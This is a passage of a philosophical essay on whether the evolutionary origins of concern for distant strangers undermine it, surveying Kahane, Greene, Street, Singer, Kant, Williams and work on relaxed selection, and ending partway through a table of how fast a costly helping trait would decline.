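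Even a successful debunking argument would only remove the justification for a belief, and the opposite belief might be just as poorly justified. Kahane shows this with an example from Joshua Greene, a philosopher and neuroscientist. Greene imagines someone who admits that an accident of evolution left him unmoved by the needs of faraway children, but still claims to be perfectly justified in ignoring them. Greene finds this claim uncomfortable. Kahane replies that an egoist could point to the reverse claim, in which someone admits that an accident of evolution made him sensitive to other people's suffering, but still claims to be justified in making sacrifices for them. Kahane thinks that if origins are what count, they support caring about nobody more strongly than they support caring about everybody.

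But the egoist's argument also threatens self-interest. Kahane cites the philosophers Stuart Rachels and Torin Alter, who point out that selection also favoured animals that cared about their own pain and death. If an evolutionary origin discredits a concern, the donor loses her reason to keep the money as well as her reason to give it away. Kahane concludes that evolutionary debunking either fails or undermines far more than its users intend, perhaps including the belief that pain is bad. This is a serious problem for critics who want to debunk concern for strangers but keep ordinary prudence.

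Kahane has another example that seems to help those critics. A man spends all his time counting the blades of grass in his backyard, and someone tells him that his own grass is nothing special, so he ought to count every blade in the world. If counting grass is pointless, counting more of it is no better. Likewise, extending a concern consistently cannot justify it if it was unjustified to begin with. The example is persuasive because we already think counting grass is a waste of time. Most people do not think this about feeding a hungry child, and a critic who does would have to argue for that view.

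### Intuitions about new problems

Greene makes a smaller claim about evolved responses. In a conference talk in *The New Science of Morality*, he compared the brain to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. The automatic settings are quick and work well in situations the manufacturer expected. Manual mode is slow, but a photographer can use it for anything. He thinks our emotional responses are like the automatic settings and conscious reasoning is like manual mode.

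The argument appears more formally in Greene (2014), in *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality*. The part of it that matters here has three steps:

1. Automatic responses are reliable only on problems with which our ancestors, our culture or we ourselves have had enough experience.
2. Many modern moral problems are not like that.
3. So on those problems we should rely less on automatic responses and more on conscious reasoning.

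People may fear snakes because of their ancestors' experience, guns because of their culture's, and hot stoves because of their own. No one has comparable experience with climate change or with aid to another continent. Greene also uses brain imaging to connect judgements about rules and duties with emotion, and judgements about the best overall consequences with reasoning. He concludes that we should give more weight to consequences on unfamiliar problems. The first three steps of the argument don't depend on that.

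Some of Greene's evidence comes from an imaginary runaway trolley that will kill five people. About 90 per cent of people approve of hitting a switch to send it down a side track, where it will kill one person. In one version of his study, only about 30 per cent approved of pushing a large man off a footbridge to stop it, while about 60 per cent of another group approved of dropping him through a trapdoor. Greene observes that if someone phoned from the bridge to ask what to do, nobody would answer that it depended on whether the caller meant to use his hands or a switch. This is fairly good evidence that intuitions respond to features that people would not defend on reflection. It doesn't show that unfamiliarity is the cause, since pushing people is not new.

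Greene applies the same thinking to distant strangers, using a comparison made by the philosopher Peter Singer. Most people think only a monster would let a child drown in a shallow pond to save an expensive suit, but they don't think this of someone who buys the suit when the same money could save a child abroad. Greene suspects that our emotions under-react in the second case because they respond to people in front of us and not to people far away. If he is right, we can't justify indifference to distant strangers by saying that the chance to help them is new. A man who reads the letter from UNICEF and feels nothing is also relying on an automatic response that developed when nobody could help people on another continent.

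Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, objects that Greene never explains how much experience makes a problem familiar. Greene cites learning to drive as an unfamiliar problem, but drivers use evolved abilities to judge distance and follow moving objects, and many rode in cars and played with toy ones as children. Guns are also recent, yet Greene treats fear of them as culturally learned. Without a clear threshold, the category of unfamiliar problems could include almost nothing, if any relevant experience is enough, or almost everything, if every detail has to match, since no two decisions arise in quite the same circumstances. Dale concludes that the idea is too unclear to be useful.

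This is a good objection to using "unfamiliar" as a technical term, but a narrower test may avoid it. We can ask whether the feature of a situation that an intuition responds to still goes together with whatever once made the response sensible. Distance passes this test for an ancestor who could do nothing for people a thousand miles away, since her distress about them would have been useless. But someone who can send a cheque can help people that far away, so for them distance fails the test. We can see this without deciding how unfamiliar global poverty is overall.

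Reasoning cannot supply all of its own starting points, though, and Greene accepts that moral reasoning has roots in intuitive responses. When the donor works out how much good her money will do, she already assumes that it is good for hungry children to eat, and evolution probably influenced that assumption. His argument gives her a reason to check a response against what she knows about the case, but not to discard everything that evolution has influenced, because she would then have nothing left to reason with.

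### Why stopping needs a reason too

Only the argument from function could show that people should abandon a norm, and only if serving that function was their reason for having it. Someone who learns that ancestry shaped an intuition, or that the intuition is responding to a new kind of problem, has a reason to re-examine it and should look for support that doesn't rest on the intuition alone. General agreement isn't enough because, as Derek Parfit pointed out, if selection explains why everyone has an attitude, everyone would have it whether or not it was justified. Kahane thinks such explanations can undermine attitudes more than Parfit allowed, because people often have only intuition to appeal to on basic questions of value.

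A person who stops helping strangers while she re-examines whether she should is still following a rule, perhaps to help only her relatives, her partners and members of her own group. That rule also has an evolutionary history, which includes war if Choi and Bowles are right. It has also lost some of its original function, because in a city of strangers, helping whoever is nearby no longer reliably helps relatives. Anyone who thinks that evolutionary origins discredit the rule of helping strangers should be equally suspicious of the narrower one.

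So the narrower rule needs its own justification. FitzPatrick cites the belief that we owe someone nothing because she is a stranger as an example of mistaking a bad reason for a good one. A critic may disagree, but the disagreement is moral, and the history of the belief will not settle it. The contractarian at least offers the right kind of reason by saying that justice requires mutual advantage. Other critics might say that the donor has stronger duties to people near her.

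The two mistakes also have different consequences. Kahane warns that if we wrongly accept that none of our beliefs about value is justified, we may fail to respond to things that are valuable. If the donor is wrong to keep giving, she loses some money she could spare, whereas if she is wrong to stop, children who could have eaten go hungry. This comparison cannot prove that she ought to give, because it assumes that their hunger might matter. But she has found no reason to rule that out, so it makes sense for her to keep giving while she thinks about it. She would have a much better reason to stop if she learned that the money never reached Darfur.

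## The view that concern for others needs no support from its origin

Some writers think the donor's concern for the children needs no further justification. On their view, caring about the children already gives her a reason to help, and how she came to care neither strengthens nor weakens that reason. If she keeps giving while she looks for a better justification, they think she is wrongly assuming that her concern needs one.

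### Carrying out adaptations

This view rests partly on Tooby and Cosmides's 1992 argument that organisms are "adaptation-executers" and not "fitness-maximizers". Selection among our ancestors left us with mechanisms that respond to particular cues, and these now produce behaviour whether or not it helps anyone reproduce. If Susan salts her eggs, for example, they think it is a mistake to ask how this raises her fitness. They would instead ask what kind of taste for salt people have, and how it once suited the body's needs and the available supply.

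Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, took up their phrase in *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. He compares an evolved trait to a screwdriver made for cross-head screws. The screwdriver won't change shape to fit a flat-head screw, and a child may use it as a chisel. The designer's intention is a fact about the designer, and nobody would find it by examining the screwdriver.

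Yudkowsky's *Thou Art Godshatter* explains why selection didn't produce creatures that simply wanted to spread their genes. An animal can't work out that eating sweet food in autumn will help it have young the following summer, but it can learn that apples taste good. Brains therefore evolved to find many things rewarding, such as eating, mating and helping siblings, because these usually led to offspring. When our ancestors became better at reasoning, they used it to get more of what they already wanted. A creature that cared only about its genes would be quite unlike us. In Yudkowsky's example, grandmothers of such a species would look after their grandchildren and then kill themselves on becoming a burden.

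An adoptive parent wants a particular child to thrive, and if the child thrives, she has what she wanted. She makes no mistake by loving a child she knows is unrelated, even if parental love evolved because it helped people raise their own offspring. She would have been mistaken if she had wanted a genetic heir and a hospital had given her the wrong baby.

Yudkowsky also cites a 1989 Canadian study by Charles Crawford, Brenda Salter and Kerry Jang. As he describes it in *An Especially Elegant Evolutionary Psychology Experiment*, adults imagined the deaths of children of various ages and estimated how great a loss a parent would feel. Their estimates rose until just before adolescence and then fell. The correlation between this curve and children's reproductive potential at each age was 0.64 with Canadian figures and 0.92 with figures for the !Kung, a hunter-gatherer people of Africa. Yudkowsky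 argues that if parents valued children as a means to descendants, even unconsciously, their grief would follow the Canadian figures.

The evidence is weaker than a correlation of 0.92 suggests. Participants only imagined parents' grief, and the study used one living people to represent all our ancestors. Anything else that made people expect grief to peak just before adolescence would also fit the !Kung curve. Yudkowsky fairly replies to the first point that imagined grief is what makes parents protect a child, since real grief comes too late. The claim about motives hardly depends on this study anyway, since few parents would stop loving a child on learning that he was infertile.

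### What "misfiring" implies

Richard Dawkins applies the same idea to strangers in a passage of *The God Delusion*, which a teaching website reprinted as *Extract 11* (2011). He asks why people in big cities are still good to strangers they will never see again. He answers that selection favours rules of thumb, which sometimes misfire, as when a reed warbler feeds a young cuckoo. He suggests that kindness to strangers is a similar misfiring, and he considers adoption an even closer parallel to the warbler's mistake.

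Dawkins also compares kindness with lust. A couple may know that sexual desire evolved because it led to children, and that the woman cannot conceive on the pill, yet want each other no less. In the same way, we still pity someone who can never repay us. He calls both feelings "blessed, precious mistakes", and adds that he means "misfiring" only in a Darwinian sense, not as a criticism.

A disposition that misfires in that sense, like the donor's concern for the children, fails only by the standard of reproduction. It doesn't follow that the person has a false belief or has failed at what she was trying to do. Adoptive parents, for example, know whose child they are raising. The warbler example makes this easy to forget because we naturally think of the bird as deceived.

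Dawkins also assumes that our ancestors could be altruistic only towards close relatives and people likely to repay them. Experiments on kindness to strangers provide evidence about whether he is right. If he is wrong, such kindness may not be a misfiring, but the donor would care about the children just as much.

Misfiring does not make a disposition valuable either. Dawkins lists xenophobia among the urges that evolved in the same small bands, and he sees it at work in the feud between the Montagues and the Capulets. Xenophobia may persist in a modern city for the same reasons as pity, so anyone who welcomes pity and resists xenophobia must be relying on something other than how the two evolved.

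### Whether selection would produce real concern

The view also assumes that people care about others for their own sake. The adoptive parent might instead want only the pleasure of seeing her child happy, or relief from the distress of seeing him hungry. Sober and Wilson argued in *Unto Others* that selection would probably have produced a more reliable motive for parental care than either of these.

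They compare two parents who both notice that a child is hungry. One feeds him because she wants him to do well. The other ultimately wants only to feel good, and she feeds him because his hunger distresses her and she wants to end her distress. The second parent's care also depends on how closely her feelings follow her child's needs. Suppose each parent notices the child's hunger nine times in ten, and noticing it distresses the second parent nine times in ten. If each acts whenever she is moved to, the first feeds the child on 90 occasions out of 100 and the second on only 81. That difference would matter a great deal over many generations.

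Sober and Wilson add that selection should have been able to produce direct concern, since a creature that can believe its child is hungry could presumably also want the child fed. They see no reason to think that such a desire would take much more energy than a desire for pleasure. A parent with both desires has two chances of being moved to help, so they expect selection to have produced both.

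The philosopher Stephen Stich raised the main objection in 2007. The pleasure-seeking parent is unreliable if she can lose the belief that helping her child will make her feel better. Ordinary beliefs change with the evidence, but selection could have made this one, or some unconscious state like it, almost impossible to lose. People who know a glass floor will hold them may still feel they are about to fall. A parent who could never stop expecting relief from helping her child might help him as reliably as a parent who loved him.

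Stich's objection seems right. Selection depends on behaviour, so it would not favour one motive over another if both led to equally good care and required the same resources. Nobody has measured how often either motive failed among our ancestors, and the figures of 90 and 81 depend entirely on the assumption that distress sometimes fails to follow. Sober and Wilson's argument still makes sincere concern plausible, but it doesn't prove that such concern exists.

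The two motives could still lead to different behavior in new conditions. If a tablet removed a parent's distress but left the child hungry, a pleasure-seeker might take it, but a parent who wanted the child fed would not accept it as a substitute for food.

### Practices that work only if people value them for their own sake

Some practices are useful mainly because people don't engage in them for their usefulness. The philosopher Bernard Williams used truthfulness as his example in *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002). He begins with an imaginary community in a "state of nature". Its members are in different places at different times, so they see different things and do better if they pool what they know. They therefore need people who take care to get things right and tell others what they have found.

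People benefit from pooling information, but someone who finds a tree full of fruit may do better to keep quiet about it. If people were truthful only when it benefited them, nobody could rely on them in the cases that mattered most. The pool works much better if they value truthfulness for its own sake. Queloz (2018), in *Williams's Pragmatic Genealogy and Self-Effacing Functionality*, calls this *self-effacing functionality*. A practice has it if it serves its function only because people don't engage in it for the sake of that function.

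Friendship seems to fit the same pattern. On Tooby and Cosmides' account, a close friend is valuable because she will help you when you are too ill to repay her. A friend who valued the friendship only for its benefits would have reason to leave at that point.

Williams's method is easy to misunderstand because it defends a value by telling a story about how it arose. As Queloz notes, one critic accused Williams of the genetic fallacy, and Colin McGinn thought the story redundant, since the usefulness of truthfulness was supposed to justify it. The first charge is mistaken, because Williams's state of nature is openly fictional and his defence appeals to needs that people still have. But this raises the question of whether the defence would still hold if people stopped having those needs.

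Williams held that something has intrinsic value if human beings need, or nearly need, to treat it as good in itself, and if they can do so coherently, meaning that it makes sense alongside the other things they value. If the need ends, the first condition fails. But Williams offered the conditions as sufficient, not necessary, so this failure would remove one argument for the value without showing that the value had gone, and a person who had come to love the truth, or her friend, would have lost nothing she cared about.

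The practice of valuing truthfulness might still decline. Parents and teachers may teach children to be truthful partly because the community needs truthful people. If that need disappeared, adults who already valued truthfulness might continue to do so, but fewer children might learn to value it. Queloz points out that concern for the truth about some subjects, such as the distant past, began at a time that can be dated and could also end.

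How strongly a genealogy supports this prediction depends on how the genealogy is used. In *Revealing Social Functions through Pragmatic Genealogies*, Queloz distinguishes three uses: identifying possible functions, arguing that an actual practice has a function, and helping to explain why the practice persists. Only the third gives much reason to expect a practice to weaken when the need for it ends. Even then, the practice may survive for other reasons, including that people value it.

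### Reasons that depend on what an agent values

Street, who used her Darwinian dilemma to argue against objectivism, proposes that an agent's reasons depend on what that agent already values. She calls this view *constructivism*. In her definition, as given in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, whether something is a reason for an agent to do a certain thing depends on that agent's normative point of view. On this view, the donor has a reason to send money because she values the children's welfare and the money will feed them.

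Constructivism does not make every impulse a reason. The donor has no reason to send the cheque if the charity is a fraud, even if she does not know it. She may also have reasons she has not noticed. If she thinks nobody should go hungry because of where they were born, and she cares about this more than about a new coat, her own values may require her to give more than she does.

This offers a way to distinguish pity from xenophobia even if both evolved in the same small bands. People can ask whether they would still feel each one if they knew the facts better, and how it fits with everything else they value. Many would find that their hostility to foreigners relies on false beliefs about them or conflicts with their own idea of fairness. Their pity for a hungry child is less likely to have these problems. Evolution has influenced the values used in this test, but constructivists don't think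 there is an independent truth that those values could fail to match.

The test also gives different results for different agents. Street accepts that there could be an ideally coherent Caligula, who valued torturing people for fun above everything else and made no mistakes of fact or logic. He would have conclusive reason to torture them. Similarly, Darwin's intelligent hive-bees might have good reason to kill their brothers, and a being that valued nothing about other creatures might have no reason to be altruistic.

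Many people will find the verdict on Caligula hard to accept, and realists don't have to accept it. If people can grasp that pointless suffering is bad in itself, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests they may, then the suffering Caligula causes is bad and he has a reason to stop, whatever he values. A constructivist can say that everyone else has reason to stop him, because they value his victims, but not that he has overlooked a reason himself. The disagreement may make little practical difference to Caligula, since a torturer with consistent values would probably ignore the realist too.

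The consistency of Street's position is also in dispute. She has said that constructivism itself is true from every possible normative point of view. *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* argues that this conflicts with her constructivism about reasons for belief. Even if the criticism succeeds, Street could give up the claim about every point of view and keep her account of the donor's reasons.

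### An agent that can rewrite its own motives

People can change their motives only slowly and with effort. An agent that could rewrite its motives at will would have to use the ones it already had to decide which to keep. Yudkowsky judges one desire by another in this way when he says that he likes the taste of chocolate but wishes it did him less harm, and that he would happily redesign either the chocolate or his own biochemistry. In *Thou Art Godshatter* he observes that people who learn about evolution don't want to spend their lives maximising their genes, partly because they have evolved tastes for novelty and complexity. He replies "So what?" to the objection that those tastes come from evolution too.

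Suppose someone offers the donor a pill that would permanently end her concern for strangers. She would save £500 a year and never regret it. But her £500 now feeds ten children, and she gives it because she thinks feeding them matters more than keeping the money. If she takes the pill, she will stop giving and they will go hungry. She faces the same choice as when she gives, so the same concern leads her to refuse the pill. It makes no difference that she would be content afterwards, because what she wants is for the children to eat.

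A donor who gave only to escape her own distress should take the pill, since it would end the distress permanently and save her the money. Sober and Wilson's question about motives therefore matters more for an agent that can rewrite itself than it did for our ancestors.

The donor's reason to refuse the pill has limits. If someone trustworthy promised to feed a thousand children in return for her taking it, her concern would be a reason to take it, because she cares about the children, not her own character. Her other motives could also outweigh her reason to refuse, for example if news of distant famines upset her so much that she neglected her family.

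Gradual change is a greater danger. The donor probably stops giving at about the point where she thinks another pound would do as much good if she kept it. If a weaker pill made her care one per cent less, she would keep a few pounds that she had almost kept anyway. By her present standards that is a tiny loss, and a small benefit such as better sleep might outweigh it. But she would then judge the next pill as someone who cared slightly less, and after enough pills she might hardly care at all. To avoid this, she has to judge the whole series in advance by the concern she has now.

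None of this would persuade an agent that had no concern for others. Suppose an agent wants only to collect stamps, and someone offers it a pill that would make it care about hungry children. It will foresee that the pill would lead it to spend money on food instead of stamps, and it will refuse for the same kind of reason that the donor refuses hers. On Street's view, it makes no mistake in refusing. A realist would say that it has a reason to care about the children, but nothing the collector wants would move it to act on that claim.

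The collector might still take the pill if it needed other people to get stamps. If they would trade only with someone who sincerely cared about them, and could tell when the concern was false, coming to care about them would be a good way to get stamps. Once it cared, it would have the donor's reason to go on caring, even if it later stopped needing anyone. A collector that could get all its stamps without help would have no such reason to start caring.

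## The view that reasoning rightly widens evolved concern

The stamp collector has no reason, by its own standards, to start caring about hungry children. Peter Singer thinks reasoning can widen a creature's concern more than this example suggests. In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), he accepts that selection gave our ancestors a limited concern for relatives, partners and perhaps their own group, but argues that once they could also reason, they were bound to find those limits hard to defend.

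Singer uses arithmetic as his model. Baboons reportedly stay away from a thicket if four hunters go in and only three come out, but larger numbers fool them. Counting a little probably helped our ancestors in similar ways. But people who can count will eventually learn to add and divide, and some will discover irrational numbers, which have no obvious bearing on survival. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator, because someone who steps on to travel a few metres may find it hard to get off before the top.

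### From nuts to nations

Singer's argument about ethics has five main steps:

1. People who live together and can reason ask one another to justify what they do.
2. A justification has to be acceptable to the whole group, so "it benefits me" is not enough.
3. So someone who justifies her conduct must count her own interests as no more important than the similar interests of others in the group.
4. If "because it is mine" is not a good reason within a society, "because it is my society" is not a good reason between societies.
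5. So ethical reasoning leads to equal consideration for everyone with interests, which includes any animal that can feel pleasure or pain.

Suppose a woman says that she may take other people's nuts but nobody may take hers. When the others ask why, she might answer that great warriors deserve more. The answer may be self-serving, but it commits her to giving any equally good warrior the same share, and to accepting less when her skills decline. Singer admits that the scene is artificial, since early societies probably relied more on custom than on argument.

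The third step needs more support, because other rules, such as "everyone should pursue his own interests" and "never lie," also treat everyone alike. Singer asks why a group should accept such a rule. If the reason is that everyone would benefit, the rule is really based on equal consideration. If somebody simply likes the rule, that is one preference to weigh among many. If the rule is supposed to be true whatever its effects, its defenders must explain what moral truths are and how we know them, which Singer thought nobody had done.

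Singer illustrates the fourth step with examples from history. A Greek tombstone of the fifth century BC praises a man for killing seven enemies and then says he brought sorrow to no one. Plato proposed that Greeks should stop enslaving other Greeks, though not foreigners. France used to confiscate the property of foreigners who died there, until the revolutionary assembly ended the practice in 1790 as contrary to human brotherhood. The Code Napoléon soon restricted the reform to people whose own countries gave foreigners the same rights, and France dropped that restriction in 1819. He thinks reasoning contributed to these changes, though a government that wanted foreigners to invest would have had another motive.

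The fourth step is the weakest. Singer allows people special obligations to their own kin, provided they accept that others have the same obligations to theirs. Citizens could claim similar obligations to their own country, on the same condition. The principle that everyone should put their own society first doesn't imply that any society matters more than another, so a man who gives only to local charities can accept it without contradiction. Consistency rules out saying that only my group counts, but it doesn't require equal consideration.

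In an afterword to the 2011 edition, Singer withdrew a related part of the argument. My interests are in fact one set among many, but the claim that they are no more important than yours is a moral claim. If no moral claims are true, this one is just another preference and cannot settle conflicts between the rest. He also conceded that someone could think it always wrong to push a stranger to his death, even to save her own life. She would not be favouring herself, but she would be rejecting the view that we should satisfy as many preferences as possible. Singer now thinks the argument needs objective reasons, which apply to people whatever they want.

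### Whether evolution undermines only partiality

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick believed in objective reasons but thought that they conflict. In his view, reason requires each of us to pursue our own greatest good and also to promote the good of all. He concluded that when these requirements conflict, we cannot use reason to choose between them, so ethics can never be completely rational (Hauskeller, 2015).

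Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, argue that evolution can break the tie between egoism and universal benevolence, the principle that one person's good matters no more than anyone else's. Selection plausibly explains why people favour themselves and their families, which in their view discredits that preference. It doesn't seem to explain belief in universal benevolence, since people who acted on it would tend to leave fewer descendants. De Lazari-Radek and Singer attribute this belief to a general ability to reason, which selection favoured because it was useful for other things. They conclude that the debunking argument undermines egoism but not benevolence. If they are right, the donor has better grounds for sending money to Darfur than for putting her own comfort first.

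Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, doubts that egoism is the right target. Selection may explain why people give priority to themselves and their kin, but egoism says that each person has reason to promote *only* his own good. Acting that way would have been a poor strategy in small, close-knit groups, so selection may better explain why most people reject egoism.

His main objection starts from the fact that the principle of benevolence requires us to count everyone's good equally but doesn't specify what is good for anyone. Most people would start with the belief that pain is bad. But selection explains that belief at least as well as it explains partiality, so if it discredits partiality, it should discredit that belief too, leaving us no reason to think that hunger is bad for the children. Some odder theories might survive, such as the view that the good life consists of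 celibate communion with God, but the resulting ethics would be very different from Singer's.

De Lazari-Radek and Singer could try to rescue the belief that pain is bad by saying that reflection supports it independently of evolution, or that we may rely on convictions this firm when we assess a debunking argument. But people who believe in putting their own children first can say the same about their belief. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could also abandon objective reasons altogether, but that would remove the threat to partiality as well. Kahane concludes that they can keep the argument against partiality or the belief that pain is bad, but not both.

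Kahane considers the reply that anyone in pain can feel directly that it is bad. He answers that knowing what pain is like is different from knowing that it is objectively bad. The distinction is fair, but I suspect many people will remain more certain that agony is bad than they are of any argument about where that belief came from.

### Acting while unsure

In *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, Mogensen and MacAskill (2022) accept for the sake of argument that evolution undermines ordinary beliefs about well-being, but reply that this may not change what we should do. A debunking argument should lower our confidence in a belief but never to zero, partly because the argument itself may be unsound. They suggest choosing under moral uncertainty by scoring each option according to each theory and weighting the scores by our confidence in the theories.

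In their example, a villain will electrocute two people unless you electrocute one. Under utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise total well-being, electrocuting the one scores 25 and refusing scores 5. A rival theory that forbids harming one person to save others reverses these scores. If pain doesn't matter, both options score 15 under either theory. Suppose debunking arguments have left you 70 per cent confident in utilitarianism and 30 per cent confident in the rival. The last row of the table extends their method to a more extreme case.

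| Confidence that pain is bad | Electrocute one | Refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 18.96 | 11.04 |
| 30% | 16.2 | 13.8 |
| 1% | 15.04 | 14.96 |

Doubting that pain matters shrinks the difference between the options but never reverses it, because if pain doesn't matter, it favours neither option. The donor's choice may be similar. If she doubts that hunger is bad for the children, she should equally doubt that it is bad for her own family, so the doubt gives her no reason to favour either.

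Not every choice works this way. The rival theory might say that electrocuting people without their consent is wrong even when it is harmless, and so favour refusing whether or not pain matters. With one set of scores for this version, Mogensen and MacAskill find that electrocuting one person is still better at 30 per cent confidence that pain is bad, but refusing is better at 10 per cent.

They also consider the objection that benevolence extends our evolved concern for kin and neighbours, and so is open to the same doubts. They answer that ordinary partial moralities stay closer to the evolved attitudes and should therefore lose more of our confidence. The impartial view could then become more credible relative to its rivals even as we became less sure of it.

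This answers half of Kahane's dilemma well, because it shows that benevolence can guide action even if debunking arguments damage our beliefs about pain. But it assumes that those arguments damage partiality more than benevolence, and anyone who can defend partiality by reflection will deny that. In an article that reuses the 2012 title, *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, Crisp (2025) connects the weakness of egoism to assumptions about personal identity as well as to evolution. Such an argument might help, since it would give people a reason to doubt egoism that doesn't equally threaten the belief that pain is bad.

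### Respect for rational beings

Immanuel Kant tried to establish our duties to others without relying on sympathy or on anyone's beliefs about well-being. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he argued that moral duties bind every rational being, whatever it feels. Rational beings can set their own ends, and he thought this gives them a dignity that makes it wrong to treat them merely as tools.

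On this view, strength and mortality affect what helps someone but not whether we owe them respect. An immortal has no use for a rescuer, but we would still wrong it by deceiving it in order to use it, and it would wrong us by doing the same, even if it needed nobody. The bargain theory can't explain why this would be wrong for a party with nothing to fear or gain.

Kant's best-known argument for *helping* people depends more on mutual need. He imagines a prosperous man who sees others struggling and wonders why he should help them. According to Kant, the man cannot consistently want everyone to be indifferent, because he may one day need help himself. Sidgwick objected that a strong man might weigh the chances and decide he would do better in a world where nobody helped anybody. Kant's argument would have even less force for a being that could never need help, because it would have no such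 chances to weigh.

Kantians have a better argument, which is that people are ends in themselves. If the donor accepts this, the children's own aims give her some reason to help them, whether or not she will ever need help. But the argument works only if a being who values its own rational nature must also value everyone else's. Singer's opponents could again object that each being can consistently put its own rational nature first.

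The two views also differ over who deserves moral concern. Singer includes any animal that can suffer, while Kant thought we should avoid cruelty to animals mainly because it makes us worse at dealing with people. Even among rational beings, Kantian respect may not settle what each of us must do. Gaus, in *The Demands of Impartiality and the Evolution of Morality*, argues that when people value different things, impartial reflection leaves several moralities open. Good-willed people have to settle the rest through their actual dealings with one another, so their duties depend partly on their history.

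### Safety and threat

Allen Buchanan, who criticised the bargain theory for excluding people who cannot contribute, later wrote *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) with the philosopher Russell Powell. The book examines how moral concern widens and answers the pessimistic argument that, if our moral feelings evolved in groups that competed with one another, concern for outsiders may go against human nature and never extend very far.

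Buchanan and Powell reply that hostility to outsiders is a conditional response. Water fleas grow protective helmets only when they detect chemicals from predators. Similarly, people may develop narrow and suspicious moralities when outsiders seem to bring disease, violence or competition for scarce food. Where people are safe and prosperous, they can develop a more inclusive morality. But to widen their concern, they also need what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, citing Buchanan and Powell, calls a "capacity for open-ended normativity", which lets them examine the norms they have and adopt new ones.

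They cite the campaigns against slavery, for women's rights and against cruelty to animals, which achieved most of their successes in the last three centuries, much too quickly for genetic change to be the cause. They also cite psychological research that links the threat of disease to distrust of foreigners. In a 2004 experiment, Jason Faulkner and colleagues showed Canadian students pictures about either germs or accidents. Those who saw the germ pictures were more inclined to favour immigrants from familiar countries over immigrants from unfamiliar ones. Propagandists seem to exploit the same response when they describe a minority as vermin or a plague.

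The speed of change is strong evidence that our genes don't fix the limits of concern. It is weaker evidence that we evolved a response to threat like the water flea's, because creatures with a general ability to learn would also become wary in dangerous places. Comparisons between countries are hard to interpret, since places with more disease are often poorer and have weaker courts. Britain grew richer for generations while its merchants traded in slaves. This is compatible with the theory, in which safety only makes wider concern possible, but it means that much of the explanation must come from argument and politics.

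If Buchanan and Powell are right, the donor's concern for strangers might shrink during an epidemic or a war. The children's hunger would be just as bad, so she would have become less responsive to a reason she still had.

### What reason adds to sympathy

This view assumes that reasoning changes what people think is right. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people usually reach moral judgements by gut feeling and invent their reasons afterwards. But he allows exceptions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that arguments by a few philosophers and religious leaders can gradually shape the feelings of a whole society. It adds that someone who learns that evolution disposed her to favour her own group can take that into account and judge the favouritism unwarranted.

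It is harder to explain why she would act on the decision. In 1981 Singer agreed with Hume that reason cannot produce action without some desire, but he suggested that reasoning creates such a desire, because people who can recognise inconsistency dislike finding it in themselves. They begin to argue impartially because others demand it, then come to prefer acting in line with their arguments, much as people who bought cars for transport discovered that they liked driving.

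Singer did not exaggerate the strength of this desire. He cited Britain's unpaid blood donors as proof that people help strangers who cannot repay them, but noted that 94 per cent of people didn't give blood and that many of them reasoned as well as the donors. He also saw that a hypocrite could argue impartially in public and follow self-interest in private without contradicting himself. He thought few people live like this because most have too much sympathy for others and too many ties to their community. So he relies partly on evolved feeling where impartial reasoning conflicts with self-interest. The donor can learn by reasoning that a child in Darfur suffers as a child next door would, but she probably minds because she already cared about children.

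A reasoner without evolved sympathy would lack that support. Singer expected rational *social* beings anywhere to develop roughly impartial standards, so the reasoner might start on the escalator if it had to justify itself to others, but it could also become a hypocrite and not be troubled by it. On his later view, it has a reason to relieve suffering regardless of what it wants, just as a man about to leave for a remote island has a reason to see a dentist even if he doesn't care today about next week's toothache. Singer accepts that having a reason doesn't guarantee acting on it, so the stamp collector could agree with every step of his argument and keep collecting stamps.

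Mogensen and MacAskill's method implies that the reasoner should help if it thinks there is even a small chance that suffering matters and no theory it takes seriously gives it stronger reasons not to. This would move the reasoner only if it wanted to do what it had most reason to do. Buchanan and Powell's theory gives less reason to expect it to help, since it may lack the human capacities that can develop in safe conditions, and peace and plenty might leave it as indifferent as before.

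Kant was the most hopeful about such a reasoner. He imagined a man who is cold by temperament and indifferent to other people's suffering but helps them because he recognises a duty, and he thought this conduct had a moral worth that warm-hearted kindness lacks. But Kant admitted that he could not explain how reason moves anyone without the help of some prior desire. Even if the cold man exists, he is a human being who grew up among other people, and he may have learned to take duty seriously from those who cared about him.

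## Whether helping disappears when selection stops favouring it

People who act on Singer's and Kant's arguments may leave fewer descendants than people who don't, however good the arguments are. If the difference is partly inherited, the disposition to help strangers could become rare. Biologists use the term *relaxed selection* for the weakening or disappearance of a source of selection that used to maintain a trait. In *Relaxed selection in the wild*, Lahti, Johnson and colleagues (2009) reviewed what happens to such traits in nature and found that relaxed selection alone allows no clear prediction.

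Whether helping lasts after its old benefit has gone depends on how it then affects the helper's reproductive success. If helping still reduces that success, selection works against it, and it should decline at a speed set by the size of the reduction. If helping is neutral, selection no longer removes mutations that damage it, so it should decay slowly, and by chance it may last longer in one population than in another. If helping brings a new benefit, it should survive for as long as that benefit does, though perhaps in a changed form. Some steamer ducks can't fly but still have wings, which they use as oars. Similarly, a habit of sharing food that once kept relatives alive might persist because it attracts mates, and it would probably become showier.

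### How fast a cost removes helping

Suppose that helping benefits everyone in a population equally, including those who never help. Helpers then differ from non-helpers only in the offspring they lose by helping, as in Hamilton's rule when relatedness is zero. If helpers leave 99 offspring for every 100 that non-helpers leave, and each offspring inherits the trait from a single parent, the ratio of helpers to non-helpers falls by 1 per cent each generation.

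When 99 per cent of the population help, the ratio is 99. When 1 per cent help, it is 1/99. The number of generations between the two, t, satisfies

99 × 0.99^t = 1/99,

so 0.99^t = 1/9,801. Taking logarithms gives

t = ln 9,801 ÷ (−ln 0.99) = 9.190 ÷ 0.01005, or about 915 generations.

At 25 years a generation, that is roughly 23,000 years. The same calculation with other costs gives the following results.

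| Fitness cost | Generations until 90% help | Until 50% help | Until 1% help | Years for the whole decline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2,400 | 4,600 | 9,200 | 230,000 |
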